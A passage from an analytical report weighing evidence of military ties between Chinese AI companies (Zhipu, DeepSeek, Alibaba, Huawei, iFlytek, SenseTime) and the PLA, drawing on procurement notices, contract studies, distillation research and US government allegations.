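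Still, the law concerns intelligence, so it can explain only some of the ties between private firms and the military. It gives an agency good grounds to demand a chatbot's user records or an engineer's help getting into a server. It's a much weaker basis for ordering a company to spend two years developing drone software, which the PLA would more likely pay for.

Tanner, writing within weeks of the law's passage, and Carlsson, writing eight years later, describe what the agencies may demand, but neither cites a case in which an agency used Article 7 to obtain a company's technology. Such cases could easily stay hidden, because the same article obliges the company to keep quiet. The strongest evidence would be a written demand, a court record or testimony from an employee who handled the request. Without such evidence, the law shows that a firm could be forced to help, but not whether any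 firm has been.

Some duties apply without an individual demand from the government. Since September 2021, companies that make network products have had to report software flaws to the industry ministry within two days of learning about them. NCSC (2023), the US government's counterintelligence centre, lists this duty among the Chinese laws it warns American businesses about. Hackers, including military ones, can use unrepaired flaws, so the rule may help China's cyber forces more than the better-known Article 7 does. Proving that the ministry passed a particular flaw to the PLA would require separate evidence.

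### What does the PLA want from AI?

Chinese military planners divide modernisation into three overlapping stages. Mechanisation gave the army engines and modern weapons, and "informatisation" connected them through networks and data. The third, now beginning, is "intelligentisation", the use of AI and related technologies to interpret the data and act on it faster. In 2017, Xi called for quicker progress towards it. Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi described it as a rare chance to "overtake" competitors, according to *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick, 2024). The PLA has published no official account of how an intelligentised war would work, and Bresnick thinks the vagueness is deliberate.

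PLA theorists see an enemy force as a system that depends on a few critical points, such as radars, communication links and command posts. Striking those points could paralyse the whole force without destroying every ship and aircraft in it. In what the PLA calls multi-domain precision warfare, AI would help officers find the weak points and choose how to attack them, using information from land, sea, air, space and computer networks. This explains why so much of the PLA's interest lies in software that merges sensor readings or recommends a course of action. Probasco and colleagues add that the PLA also hopes decision software will compensate for weaknesses it sees in its own officers.

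In April 2024 the PLA dissolved its Strategic Support Force, which had combined space, cyber and electronic warfare since the reforms of 2015, and divided its work among three new forces. The Cyberspace Force handles cyber operations and information warfare, and the Aerospace Force tracks objects in space and watches for missiles. The Information Support Force runs communications and supplies intelligence to the commands that would fight a war over Taiwan. The US Department of War says the Information Support Force has also centralised the collection and management of technical intelligence. That should make it an important customer for AI, because models can combine intelligence from several services only after someone has brought the data together.

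### What gets in the way?

Chinese military writers often complain about data. Bresnick studied 59 Chinese journal articles from 2020 to 2022 that discussed barriers to military AI. In one, writers from the Dalian Naval Academy explained that some military data was still on paper. Others wrote that the services did not share data and that records of what data existed were poor. China has not fought a war for more than four decades, so it has little combat data to train models on, and exercises are a poor substitute. Several writers wanted commercial data firms to help, but a firm can do little with records that the military hasn't digitised or won't release.

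The writers also criticised the PLA's technical standards and how it tests new systems. Their complaints deserve some weight because the writers were addressing Chinese colleagues, and open criticism of the army can damage a career. But many of them had no access to the most secret programmes, and the articles predate both the 2024 reorganisation and the current generation of language models. Bresnick notes that American forces face many of the same difficulties. Bresnick's *China Bets Big on Military AI* also questions whether the PLA has enough technically skilled people, and whether such a centralised army can make good use of software meant to speed up decisions.

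State-owned groups have long received preferential treatment, and in the past other companies often could not overcome the barriers to military work. McFaul and colleagues see signs of change. Private firms won 61 percent of the AI contracts for which they appeared as bidders, and state-owned firms won 63 percent. However, each notice lists only the three most competitive bids, so the figures would not include a private firm that regularly came fifth. The average contract won by a state-owned firm was also more than four times as large as the average won by a private firm, which suggests that the PLA still gives much of its bigger work to suppliers it has known for decades.

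Corruption has made those relationships harder to manage. In June 2024 the Party expelled Li Shangfu, a former defence minister who had earlier run the military's equipment department, and accused him of taking bribes. The following month, Party leaders ordered closer investigation of collusion between the public and private sectors. Honest enforcement should help firms that have good products but no military connections. In the short run, however, it may hurt them, because a procurement officer who fears investigators has good reason to choose a large state supplier over an unfamiliar start-up.

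## What do military purchases and research papers show?

Public documents show that PLA units want to run commercial language models on their own networks, and that private companies sell the PLA a good deal of AI-related work. The documents are weaker evidence of what the models' developers have done, or of whether the systems work. Most of them come from an investigation by two committees of the US House of Representatives, a Reuters review of research papers, and studies of contracts by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET).

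### What the PLA asked for

In *Beijing's AI Playbook*, published on 20 November, the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) reported the results of a seven-month investigation. Their main subject was American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. They questioned Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, and drew on classified briefings, closed meetings with officials and industry, and published research. They also examined PLA purchasing records, some of which name the same models that the American companies use. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) describes five of these records:

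| Date | What the PLA wanted | Models named |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Models for an office network, which users could adapt locally | Zhipu's GLM |
| January 2026 | Servers for an "intelligent command information system" | Qwen and DeepSeek |
| May 2026 | Models for writing software and building AI agents on a network with no internet access | DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and MiniMax |
| 2 July 2026 | Help with medical records and clinical decisions | DeepSeek or Qwen |
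| 10 July 2026 | A cyber range, where personnel practise on computer systems | DeepSeek |

Zhipu is the Chinese name of Z.ai.

All five records describe what a unit wanted, and none shows that a supplier delivered it. The May document is the most tentative, because the unit was only asking for comments on a planned project. The July cyber range is the closest to combat, because the PLA wanted DeepSeek to support "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration" there. But cyber ranges are used for training, so the model might be meant to give defenders an opponent to practice against. The committees identified no live operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek.

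Even if the PLA completed all five purchases, the developers may have had no part in them. A hardware supplier could have filled the January order and loaded the models itself. In May the PLA wanted models from four competing developers to work on one network, which seems like work for a software contractor. The unit that wanted medical software would accept either DeepSeek or Qwen, so it was probably not ordering from either developer.

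This arrangement is ordinary. Airbnb, for example, runs its own adapted version of Qwen on servers in the United States, where an assistant handles about 80,000 exchanges with guests and hosts a day, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). Airbnb told the committees that it had never paid a Chinese developer or signed a commercial agreement with one. A PLA hospital could also use Qwen without paying its developer, Alibaba, or signing an agreement with it. Alibaba might also be selling services to the PLA, but a request that names Qwen is poor evidence of that.

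The committees' two chairmen are Republicans who want tighter federal restrictions on Chinese models, so they had a reason to pick the most alarming notices. The public can't assess the classified annex to their report. A separate claim, that people linked to a PLA cyber unit visited Zhipu, doesn't depend on the purchasing records. The records are more credible because other researchers had already found very similar ones.

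### DeepSeek's spread through the notices

Reuters found a dozen PLA tenders from 2025 that indicated the use of DeepSeek and only one that mentioned Qwen, according to Taipei Times (2025). Such notices became more frequent during the year, according to *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, a study by Sunny Cheung and Lau (2025) published by the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research group. The study also found that some powerful institutions within the PLA backed DeepSeek while others doubted its usefulness.

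By May 2026 a single request could list four model families. The PLA may have become interested in more models as other Chinese developers improved, which would make DeepSeek less important to it. But the samples are small, and the researchers collected them in different ways.

CSET has the largest collection. *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* (McFaul and Bresnick, April 2026) describes requests for models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and iFlytek among thousands of PLA documents from the previous three years. In August 2025, for example, one unit wanted a DeepSeek system that could translate, draft documents, analyse flight paths and compare images. Other units wanted DeepSeek to help command groups of unmanned vehicles or to support propaganda and "psychological attack". The PLA is therefore interested in uses ranging from office work to combat,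 and very little can be learned about a project from the model's name alone.

One of these requests may overlap with the House committees' evidence. In March 2025 a unit in Anhui Province asked for a cyber range that would work with DeepSeek and other large models. Its request used the phrases "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration", which the committees also quoted from the July 2026 notice. That notice could be a later stage of the same project, a repeat of a failed tender, or a different unit's copy of a standard specification. Anyone who adds up examples from several studies could easily count one project twice.

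McFaul and Bresnick write that the PLA is "actively adopting" commercial language models and deploying them for military purposes. Requests alone can't prove this, and they accept that public documents don't support comprehensive claims about adoption. They were also arguing for limits on chip sales, two months after their centre published a longer and more cautious study. Still, so many units have asked for these models since early 2025 that it would be surprising if none were using one.

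When the PLA does pay for help, much of the work probably goes to companies that install other people's models. *The Private Firms Powering China’s Military AI Push* (2026), an article from The Diplomat reposted by QOSHE, identifies the supplier that the PLA barred over false bid documents as Shanxi 100 Trust, an IT company with 266 employees. The article cites it as an example of the private firms that win the PLA's AI bids. A company of that size in China's coal belt is unlikely to train a frontier model, but it could install DeepSeek on a military network and connect it to a unit's data.

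### Research papers and American models

PLA researchers have used American models as well as Chinese ones. In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers from several institutions, including the PLA's Academy of Military Sciences, had adapted an early version of Meta's open-weight model Llama into ChatBIT, a tool for answering military questions. Meta's terms prohibited military use, and the company said the PLA had no permission, but it could not take back weights that anyone could download. The researchers did not show that the PLA had put ChatBIT into service. The case is now mostly of historical interest, because Chinese developers publish far stronger models.

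A later Reuters investigation, which AsiaOne published as *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026), examined the use of closed American models. Reuters reviewed more than 80 Chinese academic papers and patents, more than 60 of which Sunny Cheung of the Jamestown Foundation had already analysed. Reuters checked the papers and found about two dozen further cases with military links. It concluded that researchers connected to the PLA and other military institutions widely use distillation, including on models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

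The clearest example comes from Unit 96941, a PLA intelligence and cyber unit in Beijing. Its researchers wanted a model that could work with military software, but they considered outside models unsuitable for classified information. They therefore asked OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to summarise computer code, then used the summaries to train a Chinese model that could run entirely within military networks. Reuters describes the code as sensitive, which seems inconsistent with the researchers' caution, because using GPT-3.5 sends text to servers outside China's control. The researchers may have judged this particular code safe to share.

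Researchers at the North University of China, which has close links to the weapons industry, used Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku to generate examples for training a program. The program classifies social media posts for monitoring and content moderation, which sounds more like work for a censor or a police force than for an army.

Some of the other examples involve a different practice, also called distillation, in which developers shrink their own model. Researchers at the PLA's National University of Defence Technology used it to fit an image-processing model on a drone. A team at the Academy of Military Sciences did something similar with a target-recognition model and tested it in simulated operations at sea. This kind of distillation doesn't require an American model, so the more than 80 papers and patents can't all be counted as cases of copying from OpenAI or Anthropic.

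The sample also can't show how common the practice is. Cheung and Reuters looked for papers about distillation, so their collection would contain many such papers even if most PLA researchers never used it. A better measure would be what share of all language-model papers from a few military institutions over a fixed period used outputs from American models.

Cheung argues that military scientists are systematically capturing the reasoning steps of Western models, which are harder to reproduce than correct answers. If so, this could save them a lot of work. But these two examples don't support the claim, because summarising code and writing sample social media posts don't require much reasoning. GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku were also old models by 2026. Researchers may since have moved on to better ones, as academic papers often appear a year or more after the work, but that is a guess.

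Anthropic told Reuters that it does not offer Claude commercially in China or to companies that Beijing controls, and that it monitors for violations. It also warned that a distilled model may lose the original's safeguards. OpenAI and the PLA did not respond. The papers show that access rules did not stop these researchers, but not how the researchers gained access.

These cases help in interpreting the Chinese notices. OpenAI did not choose to help Unit 96941, and the unit's use of GPT-3.5 does not make the company a supplier to the PLA. The same reasoning applies to DeepSeek when a PLA unit downloads its model.

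### Who wins the contracts?

Award notices are better evidence of a business relationship because they name the winner. McFaul and colleagues collected 2,857 of them for AI-related work, published from January 2023 to December 2024. They identified these notices with a keyword search and an OpenAI model, and checked by hand when the two methods disagreed. Their definition covers drones, data collection and hardware that might support AI, so some of the contracts may involve little AI. It excludes medical systems, so a contract for the medical software in the House committees' records would not count.

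A total of 1,560 organisations won at least one contract. The researchers focused on the 338 that won two or more, counting a subsidiary's contracts under its parent where the subsidiary named one. They sorted the winners into three groups based on the ownership each reported. The first group included companies that reported a state owner and the research institutes those companies run. The second included universities and other research institutes. The third included all remaining companies, which the researchers called "nontraditional vendors".

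| Type of winner | Number | Contracts | Share of contracts | Known value (million dollars) | Share of value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned companies | 40 | about 410 | 26% | 242.9 | 63% |
| Universities and research institutes | 55 | 423 | 26% | 43.4 | 11% |
| Nontraditional vendors | 243 | 764 | 48% | 100.8 | 26% |

The contract count for state-owned companies is estimated from their total and average contract values. Universities and institutes probably earned a little more than the table shows, because 36 percent of their notices gave no price, compared with just over 20 percent of the companies' notices.

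Nontraditional vendors won nearly half the contracts, but state-owned companies won nearly two-thirds of the money. Writers can cite the first figure to argue that China's private sector arms the PLA, or the second to argue that military-civil fusion has failed. Neither figure measures military importance, since cheap software that combines radar data could matter more than an expensive simulator.

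The biggest individual winners were the Chinese Academy of Sciences and its institutes, with 92 contracts, and China Electronics Technology Group, a state-owned maker of radars and command systems, with 90. The Seven Sons of National Defence won 114 between them. More than 1,200 organisations won a single contract each, accounting for roughly four in ten of the notices, and the researchers did not classify them. If most are small private companies, the private share of all the contracts is higher than 48 percent.

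"Nontraditional" also doesn't quite mean private. The label covers any company that doesn't report a state owner, and McFaul and colleagues think many of these companies almost certainly have indirect or hidden links to the state. Sichuan Tengden, a drone maker founded in 2016, is hardly independent, for example. Its founder had been a senior designer at a state-owned aircraft institute, and two provincial-level governments invested heavily in it. Tengden sold the PLA Rocket Force a combat drone, the TB-001, which the force has flown on reconnaissance missions around Japan and Taiwan. The sale is one of the first known cases in which a company outside the state-owned groups supplied a complete weapon system, and it shows that the PLA is buying from a wider range of suppliers.

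iFlytek Digital, which won 20 contracts, more than any other nontraditional vendor, raises a similar problem. Its work included speech processing, translation and software to support decisions. iFlytek owned it until 2021, when it reportedly sold its shares to a group whose ultimate beneficiaries included iFlytek executives. On paper, the contracts belong to a separate company. In practice the two probably remain close. Of the companies that the study describes in detail, iFlytek Digital has the clearest link to a well-known model developer.

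Civilian universities win military work too. Shanghai Jiao Tong University won 15 contracts and Tsinghua University won seven, including one for software that generates false targets to test drones. These contracts tie Tsinghua to the military, but they don't make Z.ai, which began there, a military supplier. East China Normal University won five contracts, including one for software to help unmanned vehicles navigate, although the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, which rates Chinese universities by their defence links, had listed it as low risk.

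The study ends in December 2024, a month before DeepSeek released R1, so it can't show who profited from the surge of interest that followed. Spending was already growing. Between the last eight months of 2023 and the same months of 2024, the number of notices rose by a fifth, from 1,039 to 1,249, and their known value rose by 12.5 percent.

In February 2026, Probasco and colleagues examined the other half of the purchasing process, using more than 9,000 requests for proposals from the same two years. They read many closely but did not count them by task, because some were vague and others covered several tasks. They found units looking for ways to forecast political unrest, detect American ships and submarines, and produce convincing fake videos. One unit wanted to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. None of the requests was for a major weapon system.

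Dividing the 2,857 awards by the 9,000 requests doesn't give a success rate, because the two collections come from different documents and nobody has matched each request to its result. Outsiders can't easily do that now. The requests are no longer online, and Probasco and colleagues left out references to individual documents because the documents are sensitive, although they invite readers to ask about sources.

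### What the public record leaves out

Each kind of document can establish only some of the four military ties. A request that names a model makes it plausible that the military uses the model without the developer's help, but does not prove it. An award notice is good evidence that the winner made a sale, but not that the developer of any model the winner installs did. A research paper can prove use, because its authors describe what they did, and it can suggest joint work if a company employs some of them. In the Reuters examples, the authors worked for military units and universities.

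These documents are unlikely to show support that the PLA gives to a company, and they also omit many purchases. The CSET award notices that listed a price totalled 535.5 million dollars over two years. If the rest were similar in size, the total would be about 730 million dollars. China's military spends several hundred billion dollars a year, so the public AI contracts account for far less than 1 percent of its budget. The PLA may spend little on AI, but more likely much of the spending is secret or part of larger weapons programmes.

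The secret contracts probably also go to different suppliers. The PLA has little need to advertise when it wants a missile or a command system from a state-owned group it has used for decades, so public notices probably exaggerate the private sector's share of military AI. But the notices also omit any closed contracts that private companies win.

This makes it hard to either clear a company or accuse one. If DeepSeek or Moonshot had a classified contract with the PLA, these studies probably wouldn't find it. But secrecy is not evidence of a contract, and an investigator who treats every gap in the record as a sign of hidden work could conclude the same about any company in China.

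## Do Chinese AI firms seek or receive military support?

American officials have accused several Chinese AI companies of helping the PLA, and most of the companies that have replied deny it. There is little public evidence of the PLA helping the companies. None of the main allegations about six leading companies (Zhipu, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Huawei, iFlytek and SenseTime) involves a company asking the PLA for computing power, money, data, intelligence or staff, though a few involve military or intelligence money reaching a company or its researchers. The most serious allegations are based on intelligence that outsiders can't check.

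### Zhipu

The House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China found that people associated with a PLA cyber unit visited the Beijing headquarters of Zhipu, known abroad as Z.ai, several times, most recently in August 2026. According to IANS, the committees linked the visitors to the 1st Bureau of the PLA Cyberspace Force, which they understood to handle signals intelligence, cyber espionage and electronic warfare. They had "moderate confidence" that the visits indicated a channel between the bureau and Zhipu. They did not say what the visitors discussed.

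American intelligence agencies use "moderate confidence" for a judgement that is plausible and credibly sourced but not corroborated enough to warrant higher confidence. If the committees used the term the same way, they were cautiously claiming only that the bureau and the company were in touch. Some of their evidence may be secret, since they had received classified briefings.

A channel could serve any kind of military tie. The visitors may have been customers, since a PLA unit had already sought Zhipu's GLM models for an office network in October 2024. They may have wanted an early look at GLM-5.3, whose safeguards Zhipu was testing that August. In September an American developer reported that Zhipu's newest model could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Mythos Preview, an American model considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Such a model would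 interest a cyber espionage unit, but it would also interest foreign spies. The officers may have come to warn Zhipu about them, in which case the company was receiving help. The timing fits all of these explanations but doesn't account for the earlier visits.

In a second allegation, Bloomberg identified four Zhipu co-founders as participants in research partly funded by CGTRI, a Chinese institute, according to EconoTimes' *Four Z.AI Founders Joined Research Partly Funded by Institute Flagged by MI5* (2026). MI5, Britain's domestic security service, had said the institute had "very strong ties" to China's Ministry of State Security, but its alert of 30 September did not mention Zhipu or the project. Seyfferth (2026), writing about Bloomberg's investigation for the German website Dr. Web, also describes the institute as a funder of the project.

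The Ministry of State Security is a civilian spy agency, so the funding would not be military support even if the institute acted for the ministry. The money also went to a research project rather than an investment in the company. The finding is still relevant to how close Zhipu's founders were to the security services, but it adds little to the claim about the Cyberspace Force.

The US Commerce Department added Zhipu to its Entity List in January 2025 for allegedly advancing China's military modernisation. Zhipu said the decision had no factual basis. The IANS account of the visits did not include a response from the company.

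### DeepSeek

The strongest public accusation against DeepSeek came from a senior State Department official who spoke to Reuters anonymously in June 2025. The official said DeepSeek had "willingly provided" help to the Chinese armed forces and intelligence services and would probably continue to do so, according to NDTV's *DeepSeek Aids China's Military And Evaded Export Controls*, a republication of the Reuters story. The official said the support went "above and beyond open-source access" to the company's models. This is a much more serious allegation than that PLA units had downloaded DeepSeek's weights, because the official was alleging that the company chose to help.

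To support this claim, the official told Reuters that procurement records of the PLA and organisations linked to the defence industry mentioned DeepSeek more than 150 times. Reuters could not verify the records, and a mention may mean only that a buyer wanted software compatible with DeepSeek. The official also said that DeepSeek had provided technology services to PLA research institutions. That would be a sale or joint work, but the official named no institution, contract or date in the published interview.

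The official also said that DeepSeek shared information about its users with Beijing's surveillance apparatus, which concerns domestic security more than the army. The official said that DeepSeek had "sought to use" shell companies in Southeast Asia to get around export controls on chips, but declined to say whether it had succeeded. Nvidia disagreed with part of this account and said its own review indicated that DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired chips. None of these chip claims involves PLA help, and if DeepSeek was looking for chips through shell companies and foreign data centres, it was using commercial channels.

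NDTV reports that DeepSeek did not answer questions about privacy, chips or shell companies, and that China's foreign and commerce ministries did not respond either.

Later findings have mostly concerned the PLA's use of DeepSeek's models. In February 2025, Norinco, a state-owned arms maker, unveiled a military vehicle that it said ran on DeepSeek. DeepSeek's R1 model had been out for only a few weeks, but anyone could download it, so Norinco would not have needed DeepSeek's help. In October 2025, a Jamestown Foundation study described procurement notices naming DeepSeek's models.

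In January 2026 Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House China committee, wrote to the Commerce Secretary that Nvidia had helped DeepSeek improve models the Chinese military later used, according to The Standard's *Nvidia helped DeepSeek hone AI models later used by China's military*. He conceded in the letter, published by the House Select Committee on China (2026), that when Nvidia gave this help, "Nothing in the public record flagged it as a military contractor." Moolenaar wrote that DeepSeek's "true nature" became clear only later, and cited the Jamestown study. But a notice from a PLA unit that wants DeepSeek is evidence about the unit, not about DeepSeek's willingness to help. The public findings since June 2025 therefore barely change the evidence for the official's central claim that DeepSeek willingly did more than publish its models.

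Several reports suggest that DeepSeek benefited from military or state support. One of them, *DeepSeek's Deception*, links DeepSeek researchers to 396 AI research projects funded by the PLA. It was published by Exiger, a company that sells tools for screening suppliers, with the subtitle "How the Chinese Military and Government Funded DeepSeek's AI Research". The number alone doesn't support that subtitle, because Exiger looked at the researchers' wider affiliations, past and present. A project could count if someone worked on it at a university before joining DeepSeek. The same search linked DeepSeek's researchers to projects with more than 40 American universities and companies, which doesn't show that those institutions funded DeepSeek either.

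If the count is right, DeepSeek has benefited indirectly from military funding by hiring people whose training the PLA helped pay for. The same would be common among Chinese labs that recruit from leading engineering universities. To show direct support, Exiger would need grants that name DeepSeek or projects that continued after the researchers joined.

A report described in the Washington Examiner's *China's AI 'myth'* makes a different claim, that two companies linked to China's state assets regulator provided early financing. Neither company appears in the shareholder reports of High-Flyer, the hedge fund that founded DeepSeek, and the report attributes their absence to disclosures that obscure state investment. Missing records can't confirm a hidden investor, and a link to the regulator need not be a military one, since it oversees ordinary state companies as well as arms makers. The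 same report points to suppliers with military links, including Sugon, which provided servers. Sugon also supplies the PLA, but buying its servers only makes DeepSeek a customer.

The better-documented source of DeepSeek's early resources is High-Flyer. The fund provided about $420 million and shared access to a supercomputer with 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips, so DeepSeek had little need to ask the army for money or computing power. In *Beyond DeepSeek*, a Stanford study of China's open-weight developers, Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues found that the company had apparently made its breakthrough with little direct state support, according to The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025*.

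In October 2026 the US Department of Homeland Security told federal civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products and other companies' products developed with them, according to SecurityWeek's *China Defends DeepSeek After US Ban of Its AI From Government Systems* (2026). The government's reasons included servers in China and the chance that Beijing could obtain sensitive data. Those concerns would apply even if DeepSeek had never dealt with the PLA.

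It is not entirely clear who responded to the ban. SecurityWeek, which carried the Associated Press story, described the response as China's. The headline of a Fortune article, *DeepSeek fires back at U.S. federal agency ban* (Chan, 2026), credited DeepSeek with calling the ban an "overstretching of the concept of national security". Chinese diplomats have used nearly the same phrase for years, so the government seems more likely to have said it.

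### Alibaba

In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that the White House had accused Alibaba, in a memo, of providing technical support for Chinese military operations against targets in the United States. The newspaper said the memo drew on declassified intelligence but did not identify the targets or the operations. The White House also alleged that Alibaba gave the Chinese government and the PLA access to customer data, including internet addresses and payment records, and that employees told the PLA about unpatched software flaws. The Financial Times could not verify the claims.

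Alibaba called the allegations completely false and suggested that whoever leaked the memo wanted to undermine Trump's recent trade deal with China. China's embassy in Washington also rejected the accusation. The Chinese government has long said that it does not require companies to break local law by handing over data held abroad.

A White House memo carries more authority than one anonymous official, since several agencies have usually had a chance to object to it, but it still summarizes evidence that the public hasn't seen. "Support for operations" could mean that Alibaba's engineers knowingly helped a hacking unit choose its targets, or only that the unit rented ordinary cloud servers under another name.

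The claim about software flaws is the easiest to connect with known events. In late 2021 an engineer at Alibaba Cloud found a severe flaw in Log4j, a free program that a vast number of websites use, and reported it to the American foundation that maintains it. China's industry ministry then suspended a security partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not told the ministry promptly. Since then the company has had good reason to report flaws to the ministry quickly, and some of that knowledge could reach the PLA through the ministry without any private arrangement between the army and Alibaba's staff. The White House alleged something more direct, and only the underlying intelligence could show whether it was right.

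In June 2026 the Pentagon named Alibaba and Baidu as Chinese military companies. Both strongly rejected the description, according to *Pentagon blacklist raises spectre of investment curbs for Chinese tech firms* (Liu, 2026). The memo, as reported, described help that Alibaba gave the PLA but no help in return.

### Huawei, iFlytek and SenseTime

Huawei is the only one of the six companies that American intelligence has reportedly accused of taking money from the PLA itself. In April 2019 The Times of London reported that the CIA had told British officials that Huawei received funding from the PLA, China's National Security Commission and a third branch of the state intelligence network. The newspaper relied on an unnamed British source, and the CIA published no evidence. Huawei said it did not comment on unsubstantiated allegations from anonymous sources. The report did not establish whether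 the alleged PLA funding was an investment or payment for goods.

There is better evidence of Chinese technology firms helping the military. In 2012 the House Intelligence Committee said former Huawei employees had given it internal documents showing that the company provided special network services to an entity that one former employee believed was an elite PLA cyber unit. In June 2019 Bloomberg found that Huawei employees had worked with members of the PLA on at least ten research projects over about a decade, on subjects including AI and radio communications. Huawei replied that it had no research partnerships with PLA institutions and was not aware of employees publishing papers on such research in a personal capacity.

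The papers are stronger evidence than the intelligence claims because anyone can read them. But ten papers from a company with tens of thousands of researchers could be the work of a few individuals, as Huawei suggested. It would take a shared grant or laboratory to show that the company itself was involved. All this evidence also predates the current generation of AI, in which Huawei matters to the PLA mostly as a maker of AI chips. A military contractor can buy those chips through a distributor.

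iFlytek has the clearest commercial record. Public award notices list the 20 PLA contracts of its former subsidiary, iFlytek Digital, so nobody needs secret intelligence to establish those sales. iFlytek's largest shareholder, the state-owned operator China Mobile, gives it a link to the state, but that isn't the same as money from the PLA.

The best-known American accusations against SenseTime concern surveillance. In December 2021 the US Treasury put the company on a list with "military-industrial complex" in its title, but the stated reason was face-recognition software that could identify Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority in north-western China. SenseTime said the accusations were "unfounded" and reflected "a fundamental misperception" of the company. The list's name could easily mislead readers into thinking the Treasury had found that SenseTime supplied the PLA.

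### How much is military work worth?

Known PLA contracts are too small to matter much to a large technology company. In CSET's study of awards from 2023 and 2024, nontraditional vendors won contracts with a known value of $100.8 million, or about $50 million a year in total. Alibaba brings in that much revenue in a little over three hours. Contracts with a known value averaged roughly $165,000.

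iFlytek Digital's 20 contracts give a sense of what a successful supplier might win. At the average price, 20 contracts would bring in about $1.65 million a year over the two years. The table compares that sum with each company's revenue in 2024, or in the year to March 2025 for Alibaba. It does not show actual military sales, and it leaves out DeepSeek because the company doesn't publish its revenue.

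| Company | Annual revenue | $1.65 million as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | $137 billion | 0.001% |
| Huawei | about $118 billion | 0.001% |
| iFlytek | about $3.2 billion | 0.05% |
| SenseTime | about $520 million | 0.3% |
| Zhipu | about $43 million | 4% |

Money from military contracts would be noticeable only for Zhipu, and even Zhipu has better ways to raise it. The company raised about $560 million by selling shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, more than five times the $100.8 million that all the nontraditional vendors in CSET's study are known to have won in two years. The military market makes more sense for a small software company that installs other developers' models, since a $165,000 contract could pay several engineers for a year.

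Secret contracts could change this assessment. A classified targeting system might be worth hundreds of times as much as a public software order, and a large company would be well placed to build it.

### What could the PLA offer, and what would it cost?

Chinese developers need computing power more than anything else, and the PLA doesn't seem to have much to spare. Its units have been posting requests for servers to run DeepSeek and Qwen, which suggests that they compete with the companies for the same scarce chips. A military supercomputer could help with a single training run, but the PLA would have to take it off other work.

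Civilian parts of the state are a more natural source of help than the military. The House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China wrote that leading Chinese developers were sustaining heavy losses with support from state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, notes that China's current five-year plan puts AI first among frontier technologies, ahead of quantum computing and fusion energy (CNAS 2026). A company that can get cheap computing from a city government has little reason to accept the secrecy rules and foreign suspicion that come with military help.

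The PLA's data is valuable for a narrower range of work. Sonar recordings and satellite images would help a company build military software, but would add little to a general chatbot. Much of the PLA's data is also badly organised, as Chinese military writers complain.

Unlike other kinds of military support, intelligence and protection are hard for a company to buy elsewhere. A military cyber unit might steal the weights of an American model or details of how its developer trained it, either of which could save a Chinese competitor months of work. It could also warn the competitor about foreign hackers. No public evidence shows that a Chinese AI company has asked for or received such help from the PLA. But such help would leave the fewest traces, so the lack of evidence for it is less reassuring than the lack of evidence for, say, a large PLA shareholding.

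The main risk of a known military tie is losing foreign business, and Huawei shows how large the loss can be. After years of warnings, the US Congress funded a $5 billion programme to remove equipment made by Huawei and another Chinese company, ZTE, from American networks. Chinese AI developers could lose American customers too, since companies can replace an open-weight model more easily than a telephone mast, although the House chairmen warn that switching could still take months.

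Military ties can also limit a company's access to chips. In June 2025 Chinese companies could legally rent restricted Nvidia chips in data centres outside China, according to NDTV, but companies on an American trade blacklist generally could not. A small PLA contract that led to blacklisting would have hurt a developer that depended on rented chips far more than it helped.

Investors are a third concern. Legal experts told Liu that the Pentagon's label increases the risk to a company's reputation and could lead to limits on American investment. The immediate reaction was mild. In a weak market the day before the formal notice, Alibaba's shares fell 1.43 percent and Baidu's rose 0.52 percent. Investors may have expected the decision or thought the label would have little practical effect.

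These penalties deter companies most before a government imposes them. Huawei has been on the Entity List since 2019 and Zhipu since January 2025, so both have already lost much of what they would risk by taking a new military contract. Blacklisting can also make a company rely more on state money. When SenseTime was about to sell shares in Hong Kong in 2021, the US Treasury barred Americans from investing in it, and the company relaunched the sale with state-backed funds among its main buyers. The state money was civilian, but it left SenseTime more dependent on a government that also controls the PLA.

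The same penalties make the companies' denials hard to interpret, because a company that wanted to keep its foreign customers would deny military ties whether or not it had them. Silence is also hard to interpret, because Chinese law can require a company to keep intelligence work secret. American officials have reasons to make a threat sound clear, especially when they want tighter restrictions. The table therefore lists the type of evidence behind each allegation separately from the company's response.

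| Company | Tie alleged | Type of evidence | Company's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu | Channel to a PLA cyber bureau, purpose unknown; founders' work on research partly funded by an institute that MI5 links to state security | Congressional finding held with "moderate confidence"; press investigation | Said its January 2025 Entity List entry had no factual basis; no reply in the IANS account of the visits |
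| DeepSeek | Willing support and services to PLA institutions; researchers' past work on PLA-funded projects | Anonymous US official; unverified procurement data; a screening company's analysis of affiliations | Did not answer Reuters' questions about privacy and chips |
| Alibaba | Support for operations against American targets; sharing of customer data and software flaws | White House memo based on intelligence, reported by the Financial Times | Called the claims completely false; rejected the Pentagon's label |
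| Huawei | Funding from the PLA; network services for a cyber unit; joint research | Anonymous source on a CIA claim; documents from former employees; published papers | Dismissed the funding claim as unsubstantiated; denied research partnerships with the PLA |
| iFlytek | Sales of speech, translation and decision software through a former subsidiary | Public award notices | No known public reply about the contracts |
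| SenseTime | Mainly surveillance of Uyghurs, on a list with a military title | US Treasury decision | Called the accusations unfounded |

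## How does Washington decide that a firm serves the Chinese military?

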